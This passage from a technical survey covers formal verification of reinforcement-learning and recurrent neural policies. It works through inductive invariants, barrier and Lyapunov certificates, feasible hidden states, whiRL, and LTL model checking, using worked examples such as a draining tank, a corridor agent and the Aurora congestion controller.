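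Pensieve's input includes measurements from the last eight video segments, and many combinations in X may never occur in practice. Zangooei and colleagues argue that this cannot make a pass unsafe. They are right, because covering too much can cause false alarms but not a false pass, as with the corridor agent's interval [−1, 1]. They suggest narrowing the ranges or adding constraints between successive measurements, which leaves the engineer to judge what can happen. They also point out that a policy that always picks the same action passes both kinds of property, so Pensieve could pass both this way and still let the video stall.

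### From one step to every step

Stalls and collisions happen in the environment, usually after several decisions. One-step checks can also rule them out if the engineer checks the right set, and this is the main response to the mismatch described in the previous section.

Let z be the complete situation of the closed loop at one step, and let g(z) be the set of situations that can follow it, under every sensor error and random outcome that the assumptions allow. Suppose that someone has found a set I with three properties:

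1. Every starting situation is in I.
2. No unsafe situation is in I.
3. If z is in I, then everything in g(z) is in I.

Then no run, of any length, reaches an unsafe situation. The proof is by induction. The first situation z_0 is in I by premise 1. If z_t is in I, then so is z_(t+1), by premise 3. Every situation in the run is therefore in I, and by premise 2 none of them is unsafe.

Only premise 3 involves the dynamics, and it concerns a single step. When the step is deterministic, g is a function, and the premise is the triple ⟨g, I, everything outside I⟩. Bounded sensor errors can be included as extra inputs. An ordinary verifier can check this triple if a ReLU network or another piecewise linear function describes the environment. However, g includes the environment as well as the policy, so the engineer again needs a model of the environment.

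In principle, this method can prove any safe agent safe, because the set of all situations that the agent's runs can reach satisfies the three premises. No suitable I exists for an unsafe agent. But a failed check of premise 3 may only mean that the engineer chose the wrong I. It is hard to find a good set and describe it in a form that a solver can handle.

### Memory has to be part of the set

The environment state s fully describes a memoryless agent's situation. If the agent has memory, the full description is the pair (s, h), because the next action depends on the hidden state h and the next observation depends on s. A small constructed example shows why a set over s alone is not enough.

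A tank gains 1 litre of water at every step. The agent can open a drain that removes 3 litres, but it has no level sensor, so it counts steps and opens the drain on every third one. Its count h starts at 0, and the drained amount is d = 3·ReLU(h − 1). The closed loop is

s′ = s + 1 − d and h′ = h + 1 − d,

so h runs through 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. The level starts between 2 and 3 litres. A level above 6 or below 1 is unsafe.

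Suppose the engineer looks for a set of safe levels and ignores the count. Premise 3 must then hold for every count, including 0, at which the drain stays shut. So if the set contains a level s, it must also contain s + 1. The set must contain 3, a possible starting level, so it must also contain 4, 5, 6 and 7, but 7 is unsafe. No set of levels works, even though the agent never overflows the tank.

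A set of pairs does work. Let I contain every pair in which h is 0, 1 or 2 and s − h lies between 2 and 3.

| Count h | Levels in I | Drained | Next level | Next count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 3 to 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 to 5 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 0 |

Each row leads to another row of the table, because a step changes s and h by the same amount and leaves s − h unchanged. All the levels lie between 2 and 5, so the agent stays safe forever. The proof depends on the relation between level and count, because listing the possible levels and the possible counts separately would again allow the pair (5, 0), from which the tank overflows two steps later.

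Now suppose the tank gains 1.1 litres per step instead of 1. The difference s − h then grows by 0.1 at every step. From a start of 3 litres, the level reaches 6.1 at step 11 and the tank overflows, so no suitable I exists. Because the network is the same in both tanks, a check of the network alone would return the same verdict for both. A check for overflow therefore has to include the inflow.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

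For the tank, a person can guess the set I. For a flying robot with six state variables, engineers usually search for a function whose values define the set. A barrier function B is at most 0 in every starting situation and above 0 in every unsafe one, and no step raises it from 0 or below to above 0. The set where B ≤ 0 then satisfies the three premises. For the original tank, with h equal to 0, 1 or 2, B(s, h) = |s − h − 2.5| − 0.5 is a barrier function.

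A Lyapunov function V is 0 at a target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If V decreases throughout the set where V ≤ ρ, for any number ρ, the closed loop can never leave that set. The closed loop is therefore safe if the set contains every starting state and no unsafe states. A Lyapunov function also shows that the system settles at the target, which a barrier function does not.

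*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to obtain such functions, which are known as certificates. Researchers train a neural network to serve as B or V and penalise it wherever it breaks a condition on sampled runs. This needs no equations for the environment, but the trained function may still break its conditions elsewhere, either because no network of the chosen form can satisfy them or because the samples missed the states where it fails. Some researchers therefore use a solver to search for a state where a condition fails, and refine the function if the solver finds one. The solver can check all states only if it has a description of the dynamics. Marzari and colleagues fairly describe certificates as moving the verification burden rather than removing it, because proving a learned certificate correct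 is itself a neural-network verification problem.

Even for a stable policy, a V that falls at every step can be hard to find. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can stand upright, and most natural measures of progress rise and fall along the way. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, ask for less. They compare the current value with a weighted average over the next M steps:

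(σ_1 V(x_1) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x_0),

where the weights σ_i are non-negative and average at least 1. If V takes the values 4, 5 and 2, the one-step condition fails, but the two-step condition with equal weights passes, because 3.5 is less than 4. Their candidate for V is the value function that the learning algorithm has already estimated, which measures expected long-run cost, plus a learned correction.

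For the system x′ = 2x + u, which has one state variable, the relaxation makes it possible to prove stability for more values of the discount factor γ. The optimal controller depends on γ and stabilises the system whenever γ exceeds 1/3. The one-step method can prove stability only for γ above 0.809. The two-step method with its best weights lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

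The relaxation gives up the property that the invariant argument needs. A run with values 4, 5 and 2 starts in the set where V ≤ 4, leaves it, and comes back. Long and colleagues acknowledge this, and what they prove is eventual convergence. An obstacle at the state where V is 5 would not affect that proof. With fixed weights, an engineer can recover an invariant from a second function. For two steps with equal weights, W = V(x_0) + V(x_1)/2 falls at every step, here from 6.5 to 6, so the sets where W is below a given number are ones that the loop never leaves. (Their appendix offers a similar conversion that allows any factor β below 1/2 in place of the 1/2. That is too loose: with β = 0.1, W rises from 4.5 to 5.2.)

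For policies already trained by others' algorithms, the researchers learned a certificate from simulated runs and tested it on sampled states, 10,000 for a pendulum and 1,000,000 for a cart with a pole. They excluded a small ball around the target, and the condition held at every sampled state outside it. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because zero failures in 10,000 independent samples is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures on about 0.03% of the states.

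The other experiments used small controllers trained together with their certificates, known equations of motion, and α,β-CROWN to prove the condition. Going from one step to three increased the certified region from 42.87 to 89.59 for the pendulum, but only from 103.26 to 113.53 for a simplified quadrotor. Verification also took longer, because the bounds must pass through several steps. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics and a policy that sees the full state, so it does not cover agents with memory unless h becomes part of x.

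*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses a certificate to compare agents on tasks they did not train on. The tasks form a sequence, such as driving a car to a goal that moves by a fixed distance each time. The certificate C(s, i) is a function of a state s and a task number i. Along successful demonstrations, it must stay at or above 0 and fall by more than some ε at every step until the car reaches the goal. It must also fall from one task to the next and be negative at every unsafe state. Starting from C(s_0, i), the certificate can fall by ε only about C(s_0, i)/ε times before it becomes negative, so these conditions guarantee that each demonstration reaches its goal safely.

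That theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and covers the demonstrations, not the agents under evaluation. The certificate in the experiments is an LSTM that Subramanian and colleagues trained on demonstrations and did not formally verify. They ran each agent on 6 or 15 unseen tasks and measured the share of steps that violated a condition. Agents with fewer violations solved more tasks. On tasks with obstacles, part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. The violation rate is useful for ranking agents, but a low rate does not rule out a collision on the next task.

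### Deriving forbidden actions from the future

An engineer can also use a set I to define Y, by forbidding at each state in I every action that could lead out of I. The verifier then needs to check only the network's individual decisions, and the engineer uses the model of the environment only to work out which actions to forbid. The most permissive choice of I is the set of all states from which some policy is still guaranteed to avoid harm.

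*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses this set to find the decision that caused a failure. It calls a state safe if some policy, starting there, avoids the unsafe condition under every possible outcome of its actions. A state is a bug if it is safe but the policy under test may still reach the unsafe condition from it. A fault is a decision in a safe state to take an action that could lead to an unsafe state.

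The difference between bugs and faults matters because harm often comes well after the mistake. Suppose a truck can change its speed by at most 1 per step and then moves that many cells. It is travelling at speed 3 with 3 cells of road left. If it brakes now, it moves 2 cells, then 1, and stops in time. If it keeps its speed, it uses up all 3 cells, and even if it then brakes, it must move 2 more on the next step. Keeping its speed was the fault, although the truck was still on the road afterwards. Every earlier state from which the policy leads to this point is a bug, but the decisions there may have been harmless.

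A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must leave the set of safe states at some step, and the decision at that step is a fault. A policy that starts in this set and commits no fault in it therefore never fails. So a per-decision property can capture a requirement about the whole future, provided someone has computed which states are safe.

Jain and colleagues first search for failing runs, using an estimate of the distance to harm to choose among possible outcomes. They then work backwards along each failing run, checking at each state whether another policy could have stayed safe. Their benchmarks include stacking blocks, sliding puzzles, trucks on a line and four control tasks, such as balancing a pole. The policies are feed-forward networks. Where the team trained the policies itself, it picked the best-performing unsafe one, so the experiments test whether the method can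 explain failures but don't measure how common they are.

The search found no failing runs in the block-stacking tasks. Elsewhere, deciding whether a state was safe usually took a fraction of a second. The most effective algorithm, a depth-first search that detects cycles, often succeeded by finding a loop of states in which an alternative policy could stay forever. Such a loop is a small invariant. The algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. In the rest, either no policy could have avoided failure from the starting state or the search did not finish. The team also ran a stricter test, which allowed a policy to depart from the original at most once in any run. For a considerable share of the bugs, one departure was not enough to stay safe.

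These results depend on a model of every possible transition. They also don't account for how likely each outcome is, so an action can count as a fault because of an extremely unlikely outcome. The method examines only the failing runs it has found, so it can locate faults but can't prove that a policy has none.

The definitions also assume that the agent observes the full state, which is a problem for an agent with memory. In the tank that gains 1.1 litres per step, a run that starts at 3 litres has a level of 4.1 at step 1 and 5.0 at step 10. The agent leaves the drain shut both times. This is harmless at step 1 but a fault at step 10, because the tank overflows one step later and opening the drain would have prevented it. But the agent has no level sensor and its count is 1 at both steps, so it cannot treat the two states differently. A useful per-decision property for this agent has to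 refer to its count, and the engineer has to know which levels can occur at a count of 1 to decide what to forbid at that count.

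## Which histories can occur

To verify the tank, the engineer had to know which water levels go with each count. For a recurrent policy, the corresponding problem is to find out which hidden states the agent can have when it makes a given decision. Marzari and Marchesini built a verification objective around this. They write H for the whole range of values that the hidden state could take, and H* for the feasible ones, which some history of the agent produces. For a recurrent policy f and a current observation o,

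violation ⇔ some h in H* gives f(h, o) ≤ 0.

Here f(h, o) is a margin, as in the robustness check, and is positive exactly when the agent avoids the forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues state the same objective using a set Y of forbidden outputs, so a violation is an h in H* for which f(h, o) is in Y.

The robustness check varies the inputs around one nominal sequence. The newer objective fixes the current observation and varies the hidden state over every value that the agent's possible histories could produce. Those histories need not be similar. For example, an agent can enter a grid cell from above or from the left, and a small ε around the input sequence for one route does not include the sequence for the other.

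Suppose an engineer knows H* exactly and wants to verify that the agent never takes a certain action in a certain situation. Some run violates this requirement if and only if a feasible hidden state leads to the action in that situation, so checking the feasible hidden states gives the correct verdict.

The problem's stated input, ⟨f, H, o⟩, does not determine H*. For example, the same corridor agent has different feasible memories at the junction if the corridor is longer. The missing information has to come from a model of the environment or from experience. Marzari and Marchesini use experience, training a classifier on recorded hidden states to recognise feasible ones.

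### Why boxes describe memories badly

Many verifiers describe a set by giving a range for each coordinate, which makes a box. An agent might use k memory units to remember which of k rooms it is in. The unit for the current room is 1 and all the others are 0, so H* contains k points. Each unit is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so the smallest box around H* is [0, 1]^k, which has 2^k corners. For k = 10, only 10 of the 1,024 corners are feasible. The box also contains points with fractional coordinates, none of which occur.

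Now suppose the agent opens a door when its memory units add up to more than 1.5, and opening the door is forbidden. The units always add up to 1, so the agent never opens it. But the box has 1,013 corners at which two or more units are on, and each is a spurious counterexample because the network opens the door there.

Neither tighter bounds on the network's output nor splitting the box can remove these, because the network does open the door when two units are on. Marzari and Marchesini also conclude that precision depends on capturing which combinations of hidden values occur, rather than on tighter bounds.

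A better description of the set helps. The constraint h_1 + … + h_k = 1 cuts the box down to a shape whose only corners are the k feasible points, and the policy keeps the door shut at every point in it. This constraint is not enough for every policy. If the agent opened the door whenever two units both exceeded 0.3, the point with two units at 0.5 would still cause a false alarm, and the verifier would also need the constraint that every unit is exactly 0 or 1. An engineer can write that down here because a person designed the memory, but a trained network comes with no such description.

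A similar problem arises with several agents. In the cooperative version of the objective, a team violates the requirement if any one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads to its forbidden action. This works when the requirement constrains each agent separately. But suppose two robots must not enter a narrow passage together. Either may enter alone, so neither has a forbidden action, and the engineer has to know which pairs of hidden states occur at the same time. Pairing every feasible state of one robot with every feasible state of the other would again admit combinations that never occur. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety.

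### What counts as feasible

Whether a hidden state is feasible depends on several choices, including where the histories have to end. Marzari and Marchesini define H* relative to the current observation, but their method concerns the hidden states the agent could have in a given state of the environment. The two differ when multiple environment states produce the same observation.

In the corridor, some histories that end in the junction observation contain a left cue and others contain a right cue, so a check that forbids turning right still rejects the correct turn after a right cue. If the environment's state records which turn is correct, the histories that end in the state "junction, left is correct" contain only left cues. To use this state, the verifier needs information that the agent doesn't have. Marzari and Marchesini justify this by noting that training methods for teams of agents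 already use the full state, although each agent acts only on its own observations.

The assumed noise also matters. The table shows a five-step corridor, where the check searches for a feasible memory at which the agent turns right.

| Histories end in | Largest sensor error | Feasible memories at the junction | Right turn found |
|---|---|---|---|
| the junction observation | 0 | −0.590 and 0.590 | yes |
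| the junction, left is correct | 0 | 0.590 | no |
| the junction, left is correct | 0.05 | 0.386 to 0.795 | no |
| the junction, left is correct | 0.2 | −0.229 to 1.410 | yes |

The right turn in the first row is the correct response to a right cue. The one in the last row is a real mistake only if the sensor can be wrong by 0.2.

The engineer also has to decide which policy produces the histories. Marzari and Marchesini record hidden states while the agent explores during training, so the data include poor but possible histories as well as good ones. The deployed agent may produce far fewer histories. Suppose the obstacles on the grid stay in place, every move succeeds, and the trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action. The agent then has only one possible run from the top-left corner, with one hidden state per step. While exploring, it may have entered the same cells by many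 other routes.

A violation on one of those routes is a real risk if something in deployment can push the agent off course. Otherwise it is a spurious counterexample. Marzari and Marchesini interpret their results as a measure of robustness to noisy or non-deterministic interaction, which is reasonable for a robot whose wheels slip. But random exploration can produce histories that no plausible amount of slipping would, so the engineer should state how much noise to expect. Exploration can also miss histories that occur in deployment, and a pass gives no information about those.

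### Retraining changes the feasible set

Changing the network also changes the feasible set, even if the environment and the requirement stay the same. For example, in a ten-step corridor with sensor errors of up to 0.05, the memory at the junction lies between 0.023 and 0.674 after a left cue. The agent turns left at every positive value, so it meets the requirement.

Suppose further training lowers the memory's decay factor from 0.9 to 0.8 per step and leaves the turning rule unchanged. The memory now lies between −0.116 and 0.331, so the agent can turn the wrong way. But if the engineer checks the new network over the old range, 0.023 to 0.674, it still passes, because the agent turns left at every value in that range.

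Retraining can change H* even when the memory update stays the same, because different actions lead to different observations. The engineer then has to work out the region again as well as repeat the proof, whereas with a single-input property they can usually keep the region X and repeat only the proof. They also have to recompute any hidden states recorded during training, using the final weights, because the final network may never produce a vector that an earlier version produced, even after an identical history.

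### The feasible set has no volume

Marzari and Marchesini also ask how much of the feasible set leads to violations, which they define as the volume of the violating part of H* relative to the volume of H. They do not state the following difficulty, which is inferred from their assumptions.

If there are finitely many observations and actions, the memory update is deterministic, and the network starts from a fixed hidden state, then each history leaves the network in exactly one hidden state. With |O| observations and |A| actions, there are at most (|O| × |A|)^T histories of T steps. Ten observations and four actions allow about 10^16 histories of ten steps, but any finite set of points has volume 0. Even if a policy collides after every history, the reachable hidden states where it fails therefore make up 0% of the volume. If runs can have any finite length, the set of reachable states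 is countable and still has volume 0.

For example, suppose a memory averages its old value with each new observation, so that h_t = (h_(t−1) + o_t)/2, with h_0 = 0 and o_t equal to 0 or 1. After ten steps, the memory can hold any of 1,024 values, evenly spaced from 0 to just below 1, and this set of points has total length 0.

Getting a useful number requires a convention, such as counting every reachable value once, weighting each value by how often it occurs, or replacing each point with a small ball around it. The results can differ widely. Suppose the agent makes a mistake when h ≥ 7/8, which happens exactly when the last three observations were all 1. Counting every reachable value once, the agent makes the mistake on an eighth of them. Weighting the values by how often they occur gives 0.001 if each observation is independently 1 with probability 0.1.

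The published figures also depend on the choice of denominator. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of a million hidden states sampled from H. The set of feasible states is finite, so random samples would almost never hit it, and the classifier must also accept points near the feasible ones. Of the accepted states, 1.42% led to a violation. The definition uses the share of H instead, which would be about 0.18%.

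The existential objective avoids this difficulty because a single feasible violation is enough, but it is still hard to check, even when H* is known. Suppose an agent observes n bits, one per step, and stores each in its own memory unit. The 2^n feasible hidden states then represent every assignment of true and false to n variables, and the layers after the memory can evaluate a 3-SAT formula on them. Checking whether any feasible hidden state causes a violation then requires deciding whether the formula has a solution. Marzari and Marchesini prove that their volume problem is #P-hard by treating the hidden state as an ordinary continuous input. The stored-bit construction gives the same hardness when each feasible state counts once.

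### When the input contains the recent history

Agents such as Aurora have no hidden state and receive their recent history as input. Each number in that input has a known meaning, so an engineer can write down some of the conditions that real histories satisfy.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, did this with the first version of whiRL. The user describes the possible starting inputs I, the bad inputs B, and a relation T(x, x′) that holds when input x′ can follow input x. The tool then places k copies of the network side by side and asks an ordinary verifier for inputs x_1, …, x_k such that:

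- I(x_1) holds
- T(x_i, x_(i+1)) holds for every i from 1 to k − 1
- B(x_i) holds for at least one i

For Aurora, T enforces the overlap between successive inputs. This reduces the number of independent inputs to five copies of the network from 150 to 42, which are the first copy's 30 plus three new numbers for each of the other four.

The links don't determine how the environment responds to an action. Where Eliyahu and colleagues could not describe the response exactly, they made T more permissive than the real environment. If verification then finds no violation within k steps, that result is still reliable, but a counterexample may contain a step that cannot happen.

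They also had to choose the starting inputs for each system. Aurora may start from any input, because an internet route can change at any moment and the controller must handle the change. Pensieve starts with one downloaded video segment and an otherwise empty history.

Some of the requirements are that the agent must eventually do something. To find a violation, whiRL searches for a loop of inputs in which the agent never does it. For a loop of two steps, the records in the input have to alternate (x, y, x, y). Pensieve's input includes the number of remaining segments, which keeps falling, so the input can never loop. For Pensieve, whiRL instead searches for a long enough stretch of bad choices. The table gives the main results, including some for DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster.

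| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | in excellent conditions, eventually change the rate | no counterexample up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | in excellent conditions, eventually raise the rate | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | under heavy packet loss, lower the rate at once | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | under heavy packet loss, eventually lower the rate | no counterexample up to k = 8, then timeouts |
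| Pensieve | when downloads are fast, eventually leave the lowest quality | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | when downloads are slow, eventually choose the lowest quality | no counterexample for k from 2 to 8 |
| DeepRM | when the cluster is full, start no job | violated at k = 1 |

In the second row, Aurora keeps cutting its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. This history is credible because a sender with a very low rate will probably see no loss or delay, so conditions stay excellent. A single-input check could have found one of these cuts, but it could not have shown that they continue.

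Eliyahu and colleagues checked modified versions of the systems. They replaced Aurora's activation functions with ReLU and retrained it, and they made Pensieve and DeepRM choose actions deterministically. They note that some of the original systems have hand-written rules that override the network. Longer runs took longer to check. The fourth requirement took seconds up to k = 3 and hours at k = 7 and 8, and at k = 9 whiRL stopped without an answer after 24 hours. They left recurrent networks to future work.

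Finding no counterexample up to k = 8 does not rule out a longer one. whiRL 2.0 can sometimes rule out longer counterexamples because the sequences it checks may start anywhere. If the agent cannot fail at k linked inputs in a row, no failure can last k steps in a run of any length. Amir and colleagues used this to prove that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss, with k = 5 and about 4.5 hours of computation.

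With k = 2, Amir and colleagues also proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions. This appears to be the requirement for which Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample. The two results can't both be right for the same network and the same definition of excellent conditions, because the earlier loop would also be a counterexample to the later query. Amir and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the two networks may have come from different training runs.

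Separately trained networks can differ in this way. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to a similar reward and looked for cases in which the controller failed to slow down despite heavy loss. They used the sending ratio, which compares how fast packets leave the sender with how fast they arrive. In some copies, the failures occurred only when the highest ratio in the recent history was at least twice the lowest. In others, the failures depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

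For DeepRM, the newer tool ignored the inputs that describe the cluster's current load. It proved that whenever the queue contains identical jobs, the network ranks starting the second job above waiting. DeepRM therefore makes the wrong choice whenever the queue contains identical jobs and the cluster is full, so the counterexamples found earlier were typical.

In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) returned to checking one evaluation at a time and used the result to train Orca, a controller that adjusts how much data a sender may have in transit. The controller must not increase this amount when the last k queueing delays were all high, or reduce it when they were all low. The verifier gives each delay its own interval and computes a bound on the controller's output. Training rewards the controller according to how much of this bound lies in the permitted range.

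To evaluate the result, Yang and colleagues split the input region into 50 pieces at every step. In the high-delay case, the verifier certified 54% to 69% of the pieces on average, depending on the type of network, compared with 24% to 44% for the original Orca.

It is hard to tell how many of the remaining pieces contain histories that could occur. The box lets the k delays vary independently, so it includes sequences that no real queue would produce. The other inputs stay fixed at the values measured at that step, so a piece can combine a long queue with a round-trip time measured when the queue was short. To rule out such combinations, an engineer would have to link the delays to one another and to the other measurements, much as whiRL links its successive inputs.

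## Objectives over whole runs

To link Orca's queueing delays to its other measurements, an engineer would have to describe how queues behave. A complete description would be a model of the environment. The policy and the model together generate the possible histories, so the engineer no longer needs to list them separately. The requirement can then apply to whole runs, and the verifier has to prove that every run of policy, memory and environment satisfies it.

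### Requirements about time

Researchers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A formula in this logic is true or false of a single run. Its basic statements concern one step, such as "the level is at most 6", and it combines them using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time:

- "Always φ" means that φ holds at every step. The tank's level always stays between 1 and 6 litres.
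- "Eventually φ" means that φ holds at some step, now or later. The pendulum eventually stands upright.
- "ψ until φ" means that φ holds at some step and ψ holds at every step before it. A robot avoids obstacles until it reaches its target. (A robot that avoids obstacles forever but never arrives violates this.)

The operators can be nested. "Eventually always at the charger" describes a robot that arrives and stays, while "always eventually at the charger" describes one that keeps coming back.

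This is enough to express the corridor agent's requirement, which is that it is never in the right-hand arm of the maze after a left cue, or in the left-hand arm after a right cue. No choice of forbidden actions at the junction could express this, because the junction looks the same in both cases. The formula can, because it refers to both the cue at the start of a run and the turn at the end.

### Where the feasible memories come from

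Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, combine the agent and its environment into a single system. Let x be the state of the environment and h the agent's hidden state. One step of the system works as follows:

1. The agent receives the observation o(x).
2. The policy takes o(x) and h and returns an action a and a new hidden state h′.
3. The environment moves to some state x′ in the set τ(x, a).

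τ(x, a) is a set because the environment may be non-deterministic. Wind, for instance, can push a lander to any of several positions. The method handles several agents by combining their observations, actions and hidden states into longer vectors.

The engineer specifies only the possible starting pairs (x_0, h_0). The policy computes every later hidden state from the observations of a run, so the engineer never has to describe the feasible set H*.

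This resolves the false alarm about the agent that keeps to one side of the corridor. The alarm arose because the engineer had to fix the readings' intervals in advance. In the combined system, h_0 = 1 puts the agent on the left, so its first reading lies between 0 and 0.1 and h_1 lies between 0.9 and 1. Because h_1 is positive, the agent stays on the left and its next reading lies in the same range. The memory can never exceed 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 or reach 0, so the agent turns correctly in a corridor of any length.

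The drawback is that someone had to specify how the walls affect the reading. For the lidar robot, this would mean modelling the building, the motors and the sensor. If the model is exact, the objective passes the first two tests of faithfulness by construction, because the verifier searches for a run that the closed loop can produce and that violates the requirement.

### Checking a fixed number of steps

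A formula about the next few steps is a finite combination of statements such as "the level is at most 6 after t steps". Hosseini and colleagues first try to check these statements with bound propagation through time. They start with a box containing all the starting pairs, pass it through one step of the system to get a box for the next step, and repeat. This is fast, but because the boxes over-approximate the reachable pairs, the method can prove a requirement but not refute it.

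Their example is a small recurrent network, without an environment, that receives two inputs x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1 at every step:

y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2), z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)), with z_0 = 0

The output z is also the memory, and it must never exceed 2. By interval arithmetic, y_1 lies in [0, 1] and y_2 in [0, 2], so y_1 − y_2 could be as large as 1. The upper bound on z therefore grows by 1 at each step. It reaches 2 after two steps, which satisfies the requirement, and 3 after three steps, which leaves the result inconclusive.

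In fact, z is always 0, because y_1 − y_2 is never positive. It equals −2x_1 if x_2 ≥ x_1 and −(x_1 + x_2) otherwise. The interval bound treats y_1 and y_2 as independent and adds the resulting error to the memory at every step.

When bounds fail, Hosseini and colleagues use an exact encoding, a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take any real value and others only whole numbers. To encode y = ReLU(v), where v lies between −M and M, a solver can use a variable δ that is 0 or 1 and the constraints

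y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ.

These constraints force y = v when δ = 1 and y = 0 when δ = 0. The program contains such constraints for every ReLU at every step. Because the same variable x_1 appears in the formulas for y_1 and y_2, the solver must use one value of x_1 in both, and it finds that the largest possible z after three steps is 0.

Each variable δ can double the solver's work. The example has three ReLUs per step, so three steps need nine variables, with 512 combinations. The interval bounds could not settle the question, but they do show that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so y_2 equals x_1 + x_2 and needs no δ. This leaves six variables and 64 combinations. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

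Two earlier methods also checked recurrent agents in a closed loop. In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the policy into a feed-forward network, which grew rapidly with the number of steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) replaced the unrolled network with a recursive encoding that needs fewer variables.

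### Why some questions have no general method

With the exact encoding, a solver can decide any formula about a fixed number of steps, given enough time, provided the policy, the environment and the starting set are piecewise linear. The δ variables have finitely many possible settings, and each setting leaves a linear program to solve.

Formulas with no time limit, such as "always φ", are undecidable in general, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using the fact that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. One classic method stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number, such as s = 0.3113. To put a 1 on top, the network computes (s + 1)/10 = 0.13113, and to remove it, the network computes 10s − 1. If the stack uses only the digits 1 and 3, s lies either between 0.1 and 0.14 or between 0.3 and 0.34, so a few ReLU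 units can read the top digit. Two stacks are enough to represent a Turing machine's tape. An algorithm that could decide "eventually the machine halts" for every such network would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. A deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many hidden states and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. In practice, there can still be far too many states to check one by one, because 32 units of 32 bits each have 2^1024 combinations.

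### Proofs about runs of any length

Undecidability rules out a method that always works, but many individual questions still have answers. Hosseini and colleagues use three kinds of evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | an invariant in which φ holds everywhere | a run that violates φ after finitely many steps |
| eventually φ | a number k such that every run reaches φ within k steps | a lasso that avoids φ, or an invariant in which φ holds nowhere |

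A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier pair (x, h). It can then repeat the same loop forever, so if φ has not held at any point so far, this run never reaches it. whiRL used the same idea for agents without a hidden state by looking for loops of inputs, but for a recurrent agent the hidden state must repeat too.

The lasso algorithm as printed does not quite check this. It reports a lasso if any pair that runs can reach at step t could also be reached at an earlier step, but the two occurrences may belong to different runs. Suppose a cart starts in cell 0 or cell 1, moves one cell to the right at every step, and must eventually reach cell 2. It can be in cell 1 at step 0 in one run and at step 1 in the other, so the algorithm reports a failure, although the cart always reaches cell 2. The paper's definition of a lasso is correct, and an implementation can follow it by requiring both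 occurrences of the pair to lie on the same run.

They search for invariants in two ways. One search collects the pairs that runs can reach after 0, 1, 2 and more steps, and stops when a step adds nothing new. For the tank that gains 1 litre per step, this happens at step 3, when the count returns to 0 and the level to between 2 and 3 litres. The other search starts with every conceivable pair and applies the system's step repeatedly. After t steps, the set contains every pair that a run can have at step t or later. If φ holds throughout this set and during the first t steps of every run, it always holds.

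These searches can miss simple invariants. Suppose a memory starts at 1, shrinks by a tenth at each step, and must never become negative. The interval [0, 1] is an invariant that proves this. But the search from the initial value finds a new value at every step (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) and never stops, while a search that begins with [−1, 1] always retains some negative values.

Hosseini and Lomuscio's earlier algorithm for "always" is more limited. It considers only the set of acceptable environment states and checks whether any action the agent might take, after any history, could move the system out of that set. This ignores how state and memory are related, so the tank that gains 1 litre per step would fail the check.

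### What the solvers managed

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds per query. In one task, Lunar Lander, the policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the craft's tilt had to be below 6, 9 or 18 degrees after a given number of steps. The table gives the range of query times across the three tilt limits.

| Steps | 2019 unrolling | 2023 encoding | 2025 method |
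|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The paper describes the gain over the 2023 encoding at larger step counts as about an order of magnitude, but at ten steps it is a factor of 3.5 to 4. Ten steps cover only a fifth of a second of flight, since the simulator runs at 50 steps per second. In a task with two or four cooperating robots, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

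An invariant avoids this limitation. In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle had to stay below 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. For a policy with two layers of 16 neurons, Hosseini and colleagues report finding an invariant for every angle limit, each in 5 to 12 seconds, and conclude that the policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. A policy with one layer of 16 neurons failed at every angle limit, which the search showed in less than 3 seconds. For a policy with one layer of 32 neurons, the search found an invariant for 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds but timed out for 6 and 18 degrees.

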